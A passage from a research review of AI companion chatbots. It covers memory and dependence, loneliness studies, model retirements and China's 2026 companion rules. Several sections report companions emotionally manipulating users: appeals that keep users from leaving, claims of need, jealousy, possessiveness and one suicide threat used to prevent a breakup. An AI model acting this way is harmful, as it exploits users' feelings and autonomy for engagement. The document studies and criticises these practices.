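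Dependence includes turning to a chatbot in place of other people, and here too memory seems to have made no difference. By the end of the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Participants had become less comfortable asking people both in the group with memory and in the group without it, but comfort did not fall in the same way among those whose model had the questionnaire profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model working from a file of facts seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. But everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so something other than the conversations may have caused the fall.

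A smaller study appears to show a stronger role for memory. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 university students talk for about five minutes a day over ten days to a voice agent that remembered earlier conversations. When students felt more strongly that the agent remembered them, they were more comfortable sharing personal matters in the next session, and they enjoyed that session more as a result.

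But every student's agent had the same memory system, so only their impressions of it differed. The measure averaged ratings of whether the agent remembered past conversations and whether it "understands me", so a student who felt understood for some other reason would have seemed to notice its memory more. Sumida and colleagues also found that students who already felt familiar with the agent and enjoyed talking to it gave its memory higher ratings later. As with the mathematics tutor, feeling remembered may be partly a result of liking the companion.

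The two large trials are good evidence that a few days or weeks of memory do not greatly change how most people feel about a chatbot, but they are much weaker evidence about dependence. As in the robot experiments, the researchers set how often and how long people talked, so nobody could lose control of their use. Participants also came from the general population, so few would have resembled the heavy users who account for most signs of overreliance.

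Neither trial tested what happens when a long-standing memory disappears, which is what the Reddit users and Chen's interviewees feared. A companion's memory could add little to the pleasure of each conversation and still be painful to lose after two years. Researchers could test this by letting people build up a history with a companion and then deleting its memory for a randomly chosen half of them, but this would be hard to justify ethically. They could instead follow users before and after an operator deletes memories for its own reasons, although affected users might differ from unaffected ones.

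### Loneliness and feeling heard

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that companions help people. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much it would help them. In another experiment, using a companion over a week consistently reduced participants' loneliness.

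De Freitas and colleagues also examined why the conversations reduced loneliness. The companion's conversational skill explained some of the effect, but the most important factor was whether people felt heard, meaning they felt that the companion had paid attention to them and understood them. This could explain why Replika's question about a man's name hurt him so much, since he had wanted someone to listen and the question suggested that nobody had.

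Memory could help a person feel heard. A companion that asks how a pet's visit to the vet went seems to have listened when the person mentioned it earlier. But a person can feel heard without the companion having persistent memory, if it responds carefully to what they have just said. The experiments on loneliness did not separate the effects of persistent memory from those of feeling heard.

Relief after a conversation may not lead to lasting improvement. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models put people in a better mood than cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. People's sense that the AI understood them was 10.3 points higher with warm models, but it fell by about 1.7 points a week across all versions. If loneliness eases because people feel heard, a week may be too short to tell whether the relief will last.

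After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no effect of warmth or memory on emotional health or on social health, a measure that combined loneliness with social connection. A conversation can comfort someone for an evening without changing how many friends they have, so this result does not contradict the loneliness experiments. The trial also recruited a cross-section of UK adults, and a companion may do more for people who are already lonely.

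## Chatbots that say they need the user

The warm models that Kirk and colleagues tested offered people attention and sympathy. Some companions also say they have needs and fears, such as a fear of being left alone. Unlike the Roboceptionist's sad face, a chatbot's message "Please don't leave, I need you!" is a request for one person to stay.

### What apps reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examines how companion apps respond when a user says they are leaving. A goodbye is useful to study because the user has just said what they want. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before they left.

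The researchers tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness. A GPT model played the user. After four exchanges of small talk, the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, using new accounts or fresh conversations so that no app could draw on an earlier chat. Two people then judged whether each reply was manipulative.

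In the first five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one of six tactics. The percentages below are shares of those 374 replies, and they add up to more than 100 because some replies used more than one tactic:

- **Leaving too soon (34%):** the reply suggests that the user is going too early.
- **Emotional neglect (21%):** it implies that leaving will hurt the companion.
- **Pressure to respond (20%):** it asks questions that demand an answer.
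- **Fear of missing out (16%):** it hints at something the user will miss.
- **Restraint (13%):** it describes holding the user back or refusing permission to go.
- **Ignoring the goodbye (3%):** it carries on as if the user had said nothing.

Flourish never used any of these manipulative tactics, and including it would lower the overall share of manipulative replies to 31%. The share also depends on what counts as manipulation. One category covers remarks like "You're leaving already?", which a friendly host might well make. Without that category, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies would still count as manipulative. Direct claims that leaving would hurt the companion were much rarer, at about 79 in 1,000.

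The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. De Freitas said in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the overall number was much larger than his team had expected.

These tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they do not depend on a long relationship. But the audit cannot show that the companies planned them. The researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and the person who created a character may have written it to be clingy. A model may also have learned clinginess in training, for example from fiction. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open, but their statement that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells goes further than their evidence.

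### Whether the appeals keep people talking

In the main experiment, 1,161 people each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. They then had to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with one of six replies, five of which came from the audit. After that, they could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which a companion from a fictional company gave one of these replies. They rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The table combines the results:

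| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: "Grabs you by the arm" | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

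All five appeals kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The best-known result, that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages people sent after the hint of something more. The multiple is so large because almost nobody replied to a neutral goodbye. The hint added less than a minute and a half to Jessie's conversations.

The comparison also favours the manipulative replies, because most of them invite an answer, while "Goodbye and take care" closes the conversation. A harmless question, such as whether the user would like a reminder tomorrow, might have kept people for a few more messages too. The experiment included no such reply, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from emotional pressure.

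Jessie's claim to need the user was the least effective appeal. It kept people no longer than "You're leaving already?", which expressed no need, but it made them much more inclined to quit the app. People also felt more strongly that the company deserved to be sued (31 out of 100, compared with 17 for a neutral reply). The hint of something more kept people longest and did not significantly raise their intention to quit, so a company that tracked both measures would have reason to choose it. But people in the quitting experiment only imagined using the app, and someone who had used it for two years might be more forgiving or find it harder to leave.

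After the chat with Jessie, people rated how angry, curious, guilty and amused they felt when they read the reply. The researchers tested whether each feeling could statistically account for the extra engagement. Curiosity helped explain why the hint increased engagement, but after the claim of need it was associated with less engagement. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five appeals, but not the extra time, which suggests that people wrote short, irritated replies. Amusement and guilt explained none of the effects.

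The conversations fit this account. The researchers read 250 in which the person sent at least one more message, and in 75% of these the person repeated that they were leaving. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Others were kind. When Jessie said she feared being left alone again, one person assured her that she had been "more than enough". A company would count both replies as engagement, though both people were trying to end the conversation.

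Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a neutral goodbye after conversations of 5 or 15 minutes. The hint worked equally well after both. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but left enjoyment unchanged at about 57. In his 2026 webinar of the same name, De Freitas added that curiosity is less likely to draw people back in if they suspect manipulation, but that people usually don't notice this tactic.

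### Jealousy, reassurance and a threat

Jessie's partners had known her for 15 minutes, but the people in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) had a much stronger reason to stay. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Ten were still in the relationship. Their companions ran on dedicated apps such as Replika and Kindroid and on general assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Thirteen participants also shared excerpts from their chats, so the researchers did not have to rely on their recollections alone.

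Some companions repeatedly asked for reassurance. When one woman said good morning to hers and told him she loved him, he asked over and over whether she meant it or only wanted him to meet some need of hers. She kept swearing she did, but "he just wouldn't believe me". A man told his companion he was tired of studying, and it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. By the next message, he was asking the companion what was worrying it.

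A chatbot's affection could also depend on what the user did. One woman's AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more. Another woman's companion acted jealous of her real boyfriend, so she began calling the boyfriend her "boy best friend". When she travelled to see him, the companion sent notifications asking why she was with somebody else.

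Other companions presented themselves as the one who truly understood the user. When a woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion said her parents might not understand how precious the experience was to her, and promised to stand by her even if nobody else did. Such a remark comforts her but also makes her parents seem less worth talking to.

Some companions made it harder for people to leave. One woman decided to delete her app after her exams because she no longer needed the support, but the companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything". In the most serious case, a woman tried to break up with a Character.AI companion who had become possessive and told her what to wear. He replied that he would kill himself if she left. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship.

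Nobody else reported a suicide threat. The sample cannot show how common any of this is, because some participants had posted publicly about their relationships and all of them chose which excerpts to share. Chen and Hiniker describe the behaviour as designed to hold on to users, but interviews and chat excerpts cannot show what a company intended. The suicide threat came from a character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel. The blocked messages are better evidence of a commercial motive, because the company chose where to put the limit, though it may not have planned the arguments.

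### The urge to give care

Psychologists distinguish the attachment system, which drives people to seek comfort when distressed, from the caregiving system, which drives them to comfort others in distress. De Freitas argues that companions can engage both. If a companion comforts a user and also appears distressed, leaving it would mean giving up a source of comfort and abandoning something that seems to need help, which he calls a "double whammy".

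The idea that machines can prompt people to care for them is older than chatbots. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) traces it to the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who wrote in the 1990s about machines that push people's "Darwinian buttons". One example was the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy released in 1996 with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. The toy could not listen or console anyone, yet owners became very attached to it. Two of the women with a RoBoHoN also looked after their robots.

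If De Freitas is right, neediness should affect people differently from warmth. Suppose Anna turns to a warm companion while her dog is ill. Once the dog recovers, she has less reason to open the app, and a friend who visits may comfort her better. A needy companion would still ask for her attention on an evening when she felt fine, and seeing her friend would not satisfy that request. She might even go home early to look after the companion.

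De Freitas therefore suggests that companions could also displace people because users may be giving a chatbot the care they would otherwise have given to others. He expects this to affect older people who have lost relatives or pets, and adolescents, whose sensitivity to others develops before their self-control. Researchers usually explain displacement by supposing that users have had enough company already, or prefer a chatbot because people are unpredictable.

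The theory leads to two predictions that he has not yet tested. Appeals for care should keep people engaged longer if researchers first strengthen the bond, for example by having participants talk to the companion repeatedly. Feelings of responsibility and guilt should also help explain why companion users withdraw from other people, even after accounting for how much comfort they seek from the companion.

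The experiments with Jessie showed that a claim of need can delay an exit by about 26 seconds on average, but they did not show that people stayed to care for Jessie. If people had stayed for that reason, guilt should have explained some of the effect, and it did not. People who replied to the claim of need were also about as likely to be polite (54%) as those who replied to "You're leaving already?" (55%), so ordinary manners are a simpler explanation for their kindness.

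However, those people had no bond with Jessie, and guilt usually arises in close relationships. About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to an earlier study by De Freitas cited in the Harvard Gazette. The comparison of 5-minute and 15-minute conversations does not settle the matter either, because it tested a hint, not a claim of need, and neither conversation was long enough for much of a bond to form. A better test would follow people who had used a companion for months and randomly vary its reply when they said goodbye.

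The interviews offer some support for the theory. The woman whose companion kept asking whether she loved him said that he might need company more than she did, since he could feel alive only while talking to her. She suspected that the platform sent some of his messages to prompt her to chat, but she still felt responsible for him. However, she was only one of 16 people. She was also in love with him, so her wish to look after him is hard to separate from her wish to be with him.

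### Moods that depend on attention

Some products show the user a companion's simulated feelings about them, or how close the two have become. Replika users earn experience points (XP) by chatting, with no daily limit, and these points raise their level. Replika's help page *What is XP and how does it work?* says that by level 30 the companion should know the user noticeably better. It ends, "More interaction means a happier Replika with a better mood!"

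Replika also gives users coins each time they reach a new level, with a bonus at every tenth level. Users earn a reward for opening the app each day and a surprise gift on the seventh day in a row. They can also buy another currency, gems, and exchange them for coins. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, states in its guide *Replika* that the companion's mood depends on what the user says, how often they chat, and how many gifts or coins they give it.

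In this system, unlike Valerie's, the companion's mood depends partly on how much attention its user has given it. A Replika user who has been busy for a week could reasonably conclude that they have let their companion down, even if it never complains, and that a purchase would help.

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has had similar features. One of its companions, an animated woman called Ani, had an "affection system" in which the user's choices in conversation affected whether she blushed or sent a heart (Euronews, 2025). According to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, xAI's own instructions described her as "codependent", so the company, rather than the user, decided that she should be needy.

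When the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026, it found that users could raise their relationship level with a companion by spending time with it and doing things it liked. Keeping a streak, which meant using the app regularly without a break, unlocked clothes for the character. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that these features create dependence. Its testers recorded what the features did, along with possessive remarks and notifications inviting users back, but did not measure their effect on users. The farewell experiments did not test affection meters either, and an audit of replies to goodbyes would miss them because a mood score can fall without the chatbot writing anything.

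### Role play, warmth and pressure to stay

The same sentence can be harmless or coercive depending on who asked for the emotion and what happens when the user wants to stop. A user writing a tragedy may ask a companion to play an abandoned lover who begs her character not to go. If she types that she has to go to bed, the begging should stop, because she is now speaking for herself.

A user's consent to role play can also be narrower than it looks. The woman whose companion threatened suicide had not read the novel he came from and at first thought he was a gentleman. She had agreed to a romance, but not to his possessiveness. His threat when she broke up with him may have suited the character, but she wanted to end the relationship rather than act out a breakup.

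Unprompted warmth is affection that the user didn't request and can ignore without consequence. When one of the men Chen and Hiniker interviewed left for school, his companion told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear about it that night. The message invited him back but didn't try to keep him from going. Another companion told a woman that talking to people might be good for her, then added that she would always have it. Both messages are close to what a supportive friend would say. Warmth can still have a downside, since the warm models in the trial by Kirk and colleagues left people sadder at parting, but it acts over weeks rather than by making it hard to leave a particular conversation.

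When a companion expresses emotion to keep a user from leaving, it makes leaving seem to hurt the companion or damage the relationship. The clearest sign is an emotional message immediately after the user says goodbye. Operators can check for this by reading their product's replies to goodbyes, as the farewell audit did. But this check would miss the companion that expressed worry about being abandoned when a man complained about studying, and the jealous notifications sent to a woman who was already with her boyfriend.

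A chatbot can also delay a user's exit without showing distress. Laws that ban emotional appeals to minors may cover "I need you" but miss "I want to say one more thing", the reply that kept people talking to Jessie the longest.

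## When companies changed or closed chatbot companions

A companion's plea can delay a goodbye, but the user still decides when to leave. Users lose that control when the operator changes or closes the companion. Replika removed a feature, Soulmate closed its whole service, and OpenAI withdrew one model from ChatGPT, brought it back and later retired it:

| Event | What users lost | What remained | Notice | Way back |
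|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic role play | Accounts and chat histories | None | Existing users could switch back from 24 March |
| Soulmate, 2023 | The whole service | Whatever users had saved | About a week | None |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | The model | Accounts and conversations | Little or none | OpenAI restored it for paying users within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | The model | Accounts and conversations | About two weeks | None in ChatGPT |

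### Replika: the same history, a different manner

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, describe what followed. Replika's parent company, Luka, tightened its age checks and, in every country, removed erotic role play, a feature for subscribers. Companions that used to flirt began replying "let's change the subject". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

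The change seems to have affected more than sexual conversations. People with free accounts, who never had that feature, also wrote that their companion's personality was different. In March, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February switch back. Its chief executive said the company had to give users "their partners back exactly the way they were".

De Freitas and colleagues attribute these reactions to identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion had become someone else. They first surveyed 101 people from Replika's Reddit communities, who rated their companion above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, and below only a close family member. Respondents also felt about as close to human colleagues as to apps and brands, so they may have been more reclusive than most people.

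In their survey of expected mourning, 120 users rated two statements about each possible loss: that they would mourn it, and that life would have less meaning. Replika averaged 64 out of 100, above every other technology but below a pet, at 75. A favourite brand averaged 47, which suggests that people agreed with these statements rather freely, so the gap between Replika and the brand is more informative than the 64.

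To study the real event, the researchers analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Posts per day quadrupled after the update, and the share that software classed as negative rose from about 25% to 38%. There was no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update. Posts mentioning mental health problems increased from 4 to 63, and posts mentioning refunds from 3 to 321.

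Grief accounted for only part of the negativity. The researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad and found that 40 expressed sadness over the loss of a companion. If that sample was typical, such posts made up about 5% of everything people wrote after the update, although the software may have labelled other grieving posts as fear or anger.

An experiment with 320 users of various companion apps tested whether a colder manner could cause such a reaction by itself. Some users imagined an update after which their companion rejected their attempts to hang out but was otherwise the same, while others imagined an update that changed nothing. Mourning averaged 51 out of 100 after the cold update and 8 after the other. When the company also let users return to the old version, mourning after the cold update fell to 39. But the same offer raised mourning from 8 to 16 when nothing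 had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

Nobody in this experiment lost a real companion, and the description of the cold update was close to one of rejection, so the scores may not match what people would feel. But the imagined companion kept its memories and all its features, so the comparison isolates the effect of a change in manner.

### Soulmate: a week to save a companion

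The app Soulmate closed later in 2023. Its users had about a week's notice, according to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which compares 30 changes and closures at companion services. The study found no practical help from the operator, such as a tool for exporting conversations.

For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Banks asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described it as a metaphorical or literal death. According to a page from the Syracuse University iSchool, where Banks is a professor, a few were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. Users supported each other in online forums, and some held digital funerals.

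Most of these users coped by recording their companion's persona and recreating it on another platform, often with the companion's help. A user could ask it to describe its character, then paste the description into a different app. The week's notice gave them time to do this, a chance Replika's users did not have before the update.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises Banks's finding that people who thought of their companion as portable tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere. Those who thought it belonged to one particular app grieved for it as irrevocably dead.

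Open-ended answers from 58 volunteers show the range of reactions but not how common each was among Soulmate's users. Banks also collected the answers within days of the closure, too early to learn how long the grief lasted or whether people stayed with the copies they had made.

### GPT-4o: removed, restored and retired

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model that OpenAI did not sell as a companion. It was ChatGPT's default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*).

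Users who chose the restored GPT-4o did not always get answers from it. In late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. People who turned to GPT-4o for comfort could therefore be moved to another model while they were upset.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to change how they worked and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". According to OpenAI, newer models now had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

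The 0.1% figure probably understates demand for GPT-4o. If it counts all ChatGPT users, it includes the many who could not select the model because they had no paid plan.

Wu notes that OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so part of what users missed may have been what the company was trying to reduce.

The retirement did not delete people's conversations, which continue with newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The page does not mention saved memories, but ChatGPT keeps them outside the model, so the newer models could presumably still use them. A user could reopen an old conversation and get an answer from a model that had the same facts but wrote in a different manner.

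GPT-4o also remained available through OpenAI's API, the paid service that lets other software use its models. But on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The most recent version it kept dated from November 2024, so someone with the skill to rebuild a companion through the API would have got an earlier GPT-4o than the one they had been talking to.

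Lai studied the first removal using 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or creative projects. One person regretted not having had "a chance to say goodbye", while others complained that GPT-5 was less creative. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found a similar mix of heartbreak and performance complaints among Japanese and English speakers.

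Some of the anger was about losing a choice, and a person can object to a forced switch without being attached to the chatbot. Posts that mentioned the loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief or betrayal.

Wu followed the protest until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Activity peaked around the final retirement, so two weeks' notice and six months of extra access had not ended the opposition. In 42% of the posts with a specific demand, users wanted access to GPT-4o kept or restored, while in about 1% they asked for compensation or another remedy. Only 2% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives.

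### Facts, manner or the model itself

These events are a rough test of what users regard as the companion's identity. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that people recognise a companion by its appearance, its manner and their shared history, and that the weight of each varies. Users may also identify a language-model companion with one particular model.

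After the company changed Replika, users still had their companion's name and their old conversations, but many felt that the companion was gone. De Freitas and colleagues point to earlier research with a similar result for humans. People are more likely to judge that someone has become a different person after a change in morality or personality than after memory loss, and families judge relatives with degenerative brain diseases in the same way.

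Wu also found that shared history was a less common reason for keeping GPT-4o than its manner. Among posts that gave a reason, these were the shares:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Benefits to society | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

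The low figure for shared history is hard to interpret. Users still had their conversations, so they had less reason to complain about them. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts and could assign each one at most two reasons. A post about a long relationship might fit the first category as well as the last. In an early check on 200 posts, a human coder and a panel of five models agreed less about shared history than about any other reason in the table.

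Losing a chatbot's memory might matter more if nothing else were lost, but each of these events involved other losses too. The nearest case is Chai, a companion app that experimentally limited the visible chat history to the latest 14 days. Do and colleagues report that users objected because they went back to old conversations to relive and resume them. One of Chen's interviewees grieved when their AI forgot them, which also suggests that memory may matter by itself.

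Some users identified the companion with the model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another, in the Reddit community that *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examines, described a companion on a new model as "not a continuity, not the same being". Other users moved companions between models without this difficulty. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes one who said, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid."

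Users know a model only through what it writes, so it is difficult to separate the model from its way of writing. The person who missed Rui might have been satisfied if GPT-5 had written exactly as GPT-4o did, or might have rejected even a perfect imitation after learning that it came from GPT-5. Researchers could test this by showing users unlabelled replies from both models and asking which came from their companion.

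*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the protesters' claim that GPT-4o's successors were colder, and concluded that empathy had not changed. Users could still be right that the chatbot's manner was different. Two replies can be equally empathetic but differ in humour, rhythm or pet names, which people use to recognise a familiar voice.

Another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that the relationship matters apart from all of these. They asked 302 companion users to imagine one of three updates:

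| Imagined update | Companion seems a different one (0–100) | Mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Understands language better | 46 | 21 |
| Talks to over 8,000 other users and loves over 600 of them | 57 | 40 |

People mourned the companion with 600 other loves almost twice as much as the one with better language skills, even though the first had not forgotten anything or become colder. Better language also made the companion seem considerably different, but it raised mourning by only 7 points. People can apparently accept that a companion has changed without grieving much, as long as the change does not make them feel less important to it.

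### Neither present nor gone

Ambiguous loss is the loss of someone who is neither fully present nor fully gone. The family therapist Pauline Boss, who introduced the term, described two forms. In one, the person is physically absent but still present in the family's thoughts, like a soldier missing in action. In the other, the person is physically there but no longer the person the family knew, like a parent with advanced dementia. In both cases relatives don't know whether to hope or to mourn.

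Poonsiriwong and colleagues apply the idea to companions, based on a close reading of about 800 Reddit posts. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the platform, so they could believe it still existed behind a new filter or model and needed rescuing. Users who thought the change was reversible tended to keep trying to undo it. One repeatedly loaded archives of old conversations into a chatbot, watched it "glitch, and die again", and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". Users who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

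Replika best fits the idea of ambiguous loss. The companion kept its name and stayed in the same app but behaved differently, as a relative with dementia might. For seven weeks, users did not know whether its old manner would return. Subscribers who had simply enjoyed the erotic role play, though, knew what they had lost, and it had little to do with the companion's identity.

Soulmate's closure did not at first fit the idea of ambiguous loss well, because the service ended on a known date and did not come back. The loss became ambiguous later for users who rebuilt their companions. Someone who had "partially" recreated a companion on Gemini, as one Reddit user put it, had a partner who was partly there. The loss was more definite for users who believed that their companion belonged to Soulmate.

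GPT-4o's first removal became ambiguous when OpenAI reversed it. The reversal showed users that protest could bring a companion back, which gave them a reason to keep hoping after the final retirement. Between the model's return and its retirement, users could not be sure which model would reply because of automatic switching. The retirement had a clear date, unlike Jibo's farewell, but users' old conversations remained and an earlier version of GPT-4o still ran in the API. People who identified the companion with its manner could keep trying to recreate that manner by changing the settings on a newer model.

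The evidence that ambiguity makes grief worse is weak. Nobody measured it in these users, and people who are more distressed may be more inclined to believe that a loss is reversible. The experiment on cold updates even seems to suggest the opposite, since the option to return to the old version reduced mourning. That may be because participants imagined an option that worked. The Reddit users were attempting repairs themselves and failing, which could prolong grief instead.

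### Who posts and who volunteers

People who are heartbroken over a chatbot are more likely to post about it, or to answer a researcher's questions, than people who were less affected. The posts Lai collected came from only 381 accounts. Wu's came from 6,270 accounts, which posted about ten times each on average, so percentages of posts can't be read as percentages of people. Replika's chief executive used the company's online communities to help recruit the people who rated how much they would mourn.

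Comparing a community with itself over time removes part of this bias. Do and colleagues analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments posted around 19 changes or closures, from 90 days before each to 14 days after. On average, the odds that a message expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, though the margin of error for suicidal thoughts included no change. If 2% of messages had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%.

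Suicidal expression increased more when a change removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a model or romantic role play. Loneliness increased more when the operator gave no practical help. Advance notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, but 19 events are too few to rule out an effect. In an earlier experiment that Do and colleagues cite, warning people before an immersive AI conversation ended reduced their sense of loss.

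Even with this comparison, we can't know whether regular members became more distressed or distressed people arrived to post. Posts about Replika quadrupled, which shows how quickly the mix of writers might change. The researchers also included most events only if there was evidence that people reacted badly, so the average does not describe a typical update. And software that detects suicidal language may wrongly flag a post saying that a company has killed the writer's companion.

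Forum posts can also understate users' grief, because some people may be too ashamed to tell anyone they are grieving for a chatbot, and others may delete the app and never visit the forum again.

The experiment on cold updates is less vulnerable to this problem. Its participants came from a general survey site, most regarded their companion as a friend, and 77% had no subscription. They still expected to mourn a companion that turned cold, but they were only imagining the change. The surveys and posts about real losses come from people who chose to describe them. An operator could get better evidence by surveying a random sample of its users before and after a planned change. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement 15 days before carrying it out, which was enough time to ask the first round of questions.

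## China's companion rules and the closures of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed the parts of their Chinese chatbots where users created characters and talked to them. ByteDance and Alibaba did so on 15 July, the day China's first national rules for AI companions took effect. The rules ban virtual partners for minors, but the companies closed these features to adults as well.

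### What the rules cover

On 10 April 2026, five government bodies, including China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, contains all 32 articles.

Article 2 applies the Measures to AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public continuous emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research fall outside the Measures unless they involve such interaction. The Measures do not apply when Anna asks a chatbot once how to treat a vomiting dog, but they probably apply when a character with a name and a personality asks after Biscuit every evening.

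The word "continuous" was added after the regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), published a draft for comment in December. The draft's second article covered any product that imitated a human personality and interacted emotionally with people, and it listed no exclusions.

The Measures do not regulate persistent memory itself, but memory can help bring a service within their scope. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, made this point in *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (科技日报 [Science and Technology Daily], 2026). Sang linked the closures to the characters' long-term memory and persona settings, which can sustain an emotional relationship and make users feel they are talking to a real person.

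The Measures could also cover robots, since Article 2 does not depend on the device. Legal Daily (法治日报) asked lawyers about companion robots in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), after one maker announced more than 13,000 orders for a life-size model. The law professor Zhang Li treated the Measures as part of the law on such robots but said they still needed more detailed standards. Zhang also recommended that home robots process data locally where possible.

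### What operators must do

Article 8 forbids operators from excessively pandering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. The wording seems to require harm to relationships as well as dependence, so a user's attachment alone would not prove a violation. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) joins dependence and harm to relationships with "or", which would make the ban much wider. Article 10 also forbids operators from aiming to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

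Article 14 bans virtual partners and relatives only for minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other service the Measures cover. Operators must also try to identify minors and switch them to a restricted mode, in which guardians can block particular characters and limit spending.

Under Article 18, operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and remind them again with a pop-up or similar notice if they show signs of dependence. Operators must also give every user a reminder about the time after each two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents the two-hour reminder as required only for dependent users, but the full text of the rules contains no such limit.

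Article 19 requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to exit by a button, a voice command, a keyword or similar means, and forbids it to hold the user back by continuing the interaction. This seems broad enough to cover both Jessie's claim to need the user and her hint that she has one more thing to say, and it protects adults as well as minors. It is less clear whether the article applies when someone types that they are going to bed.

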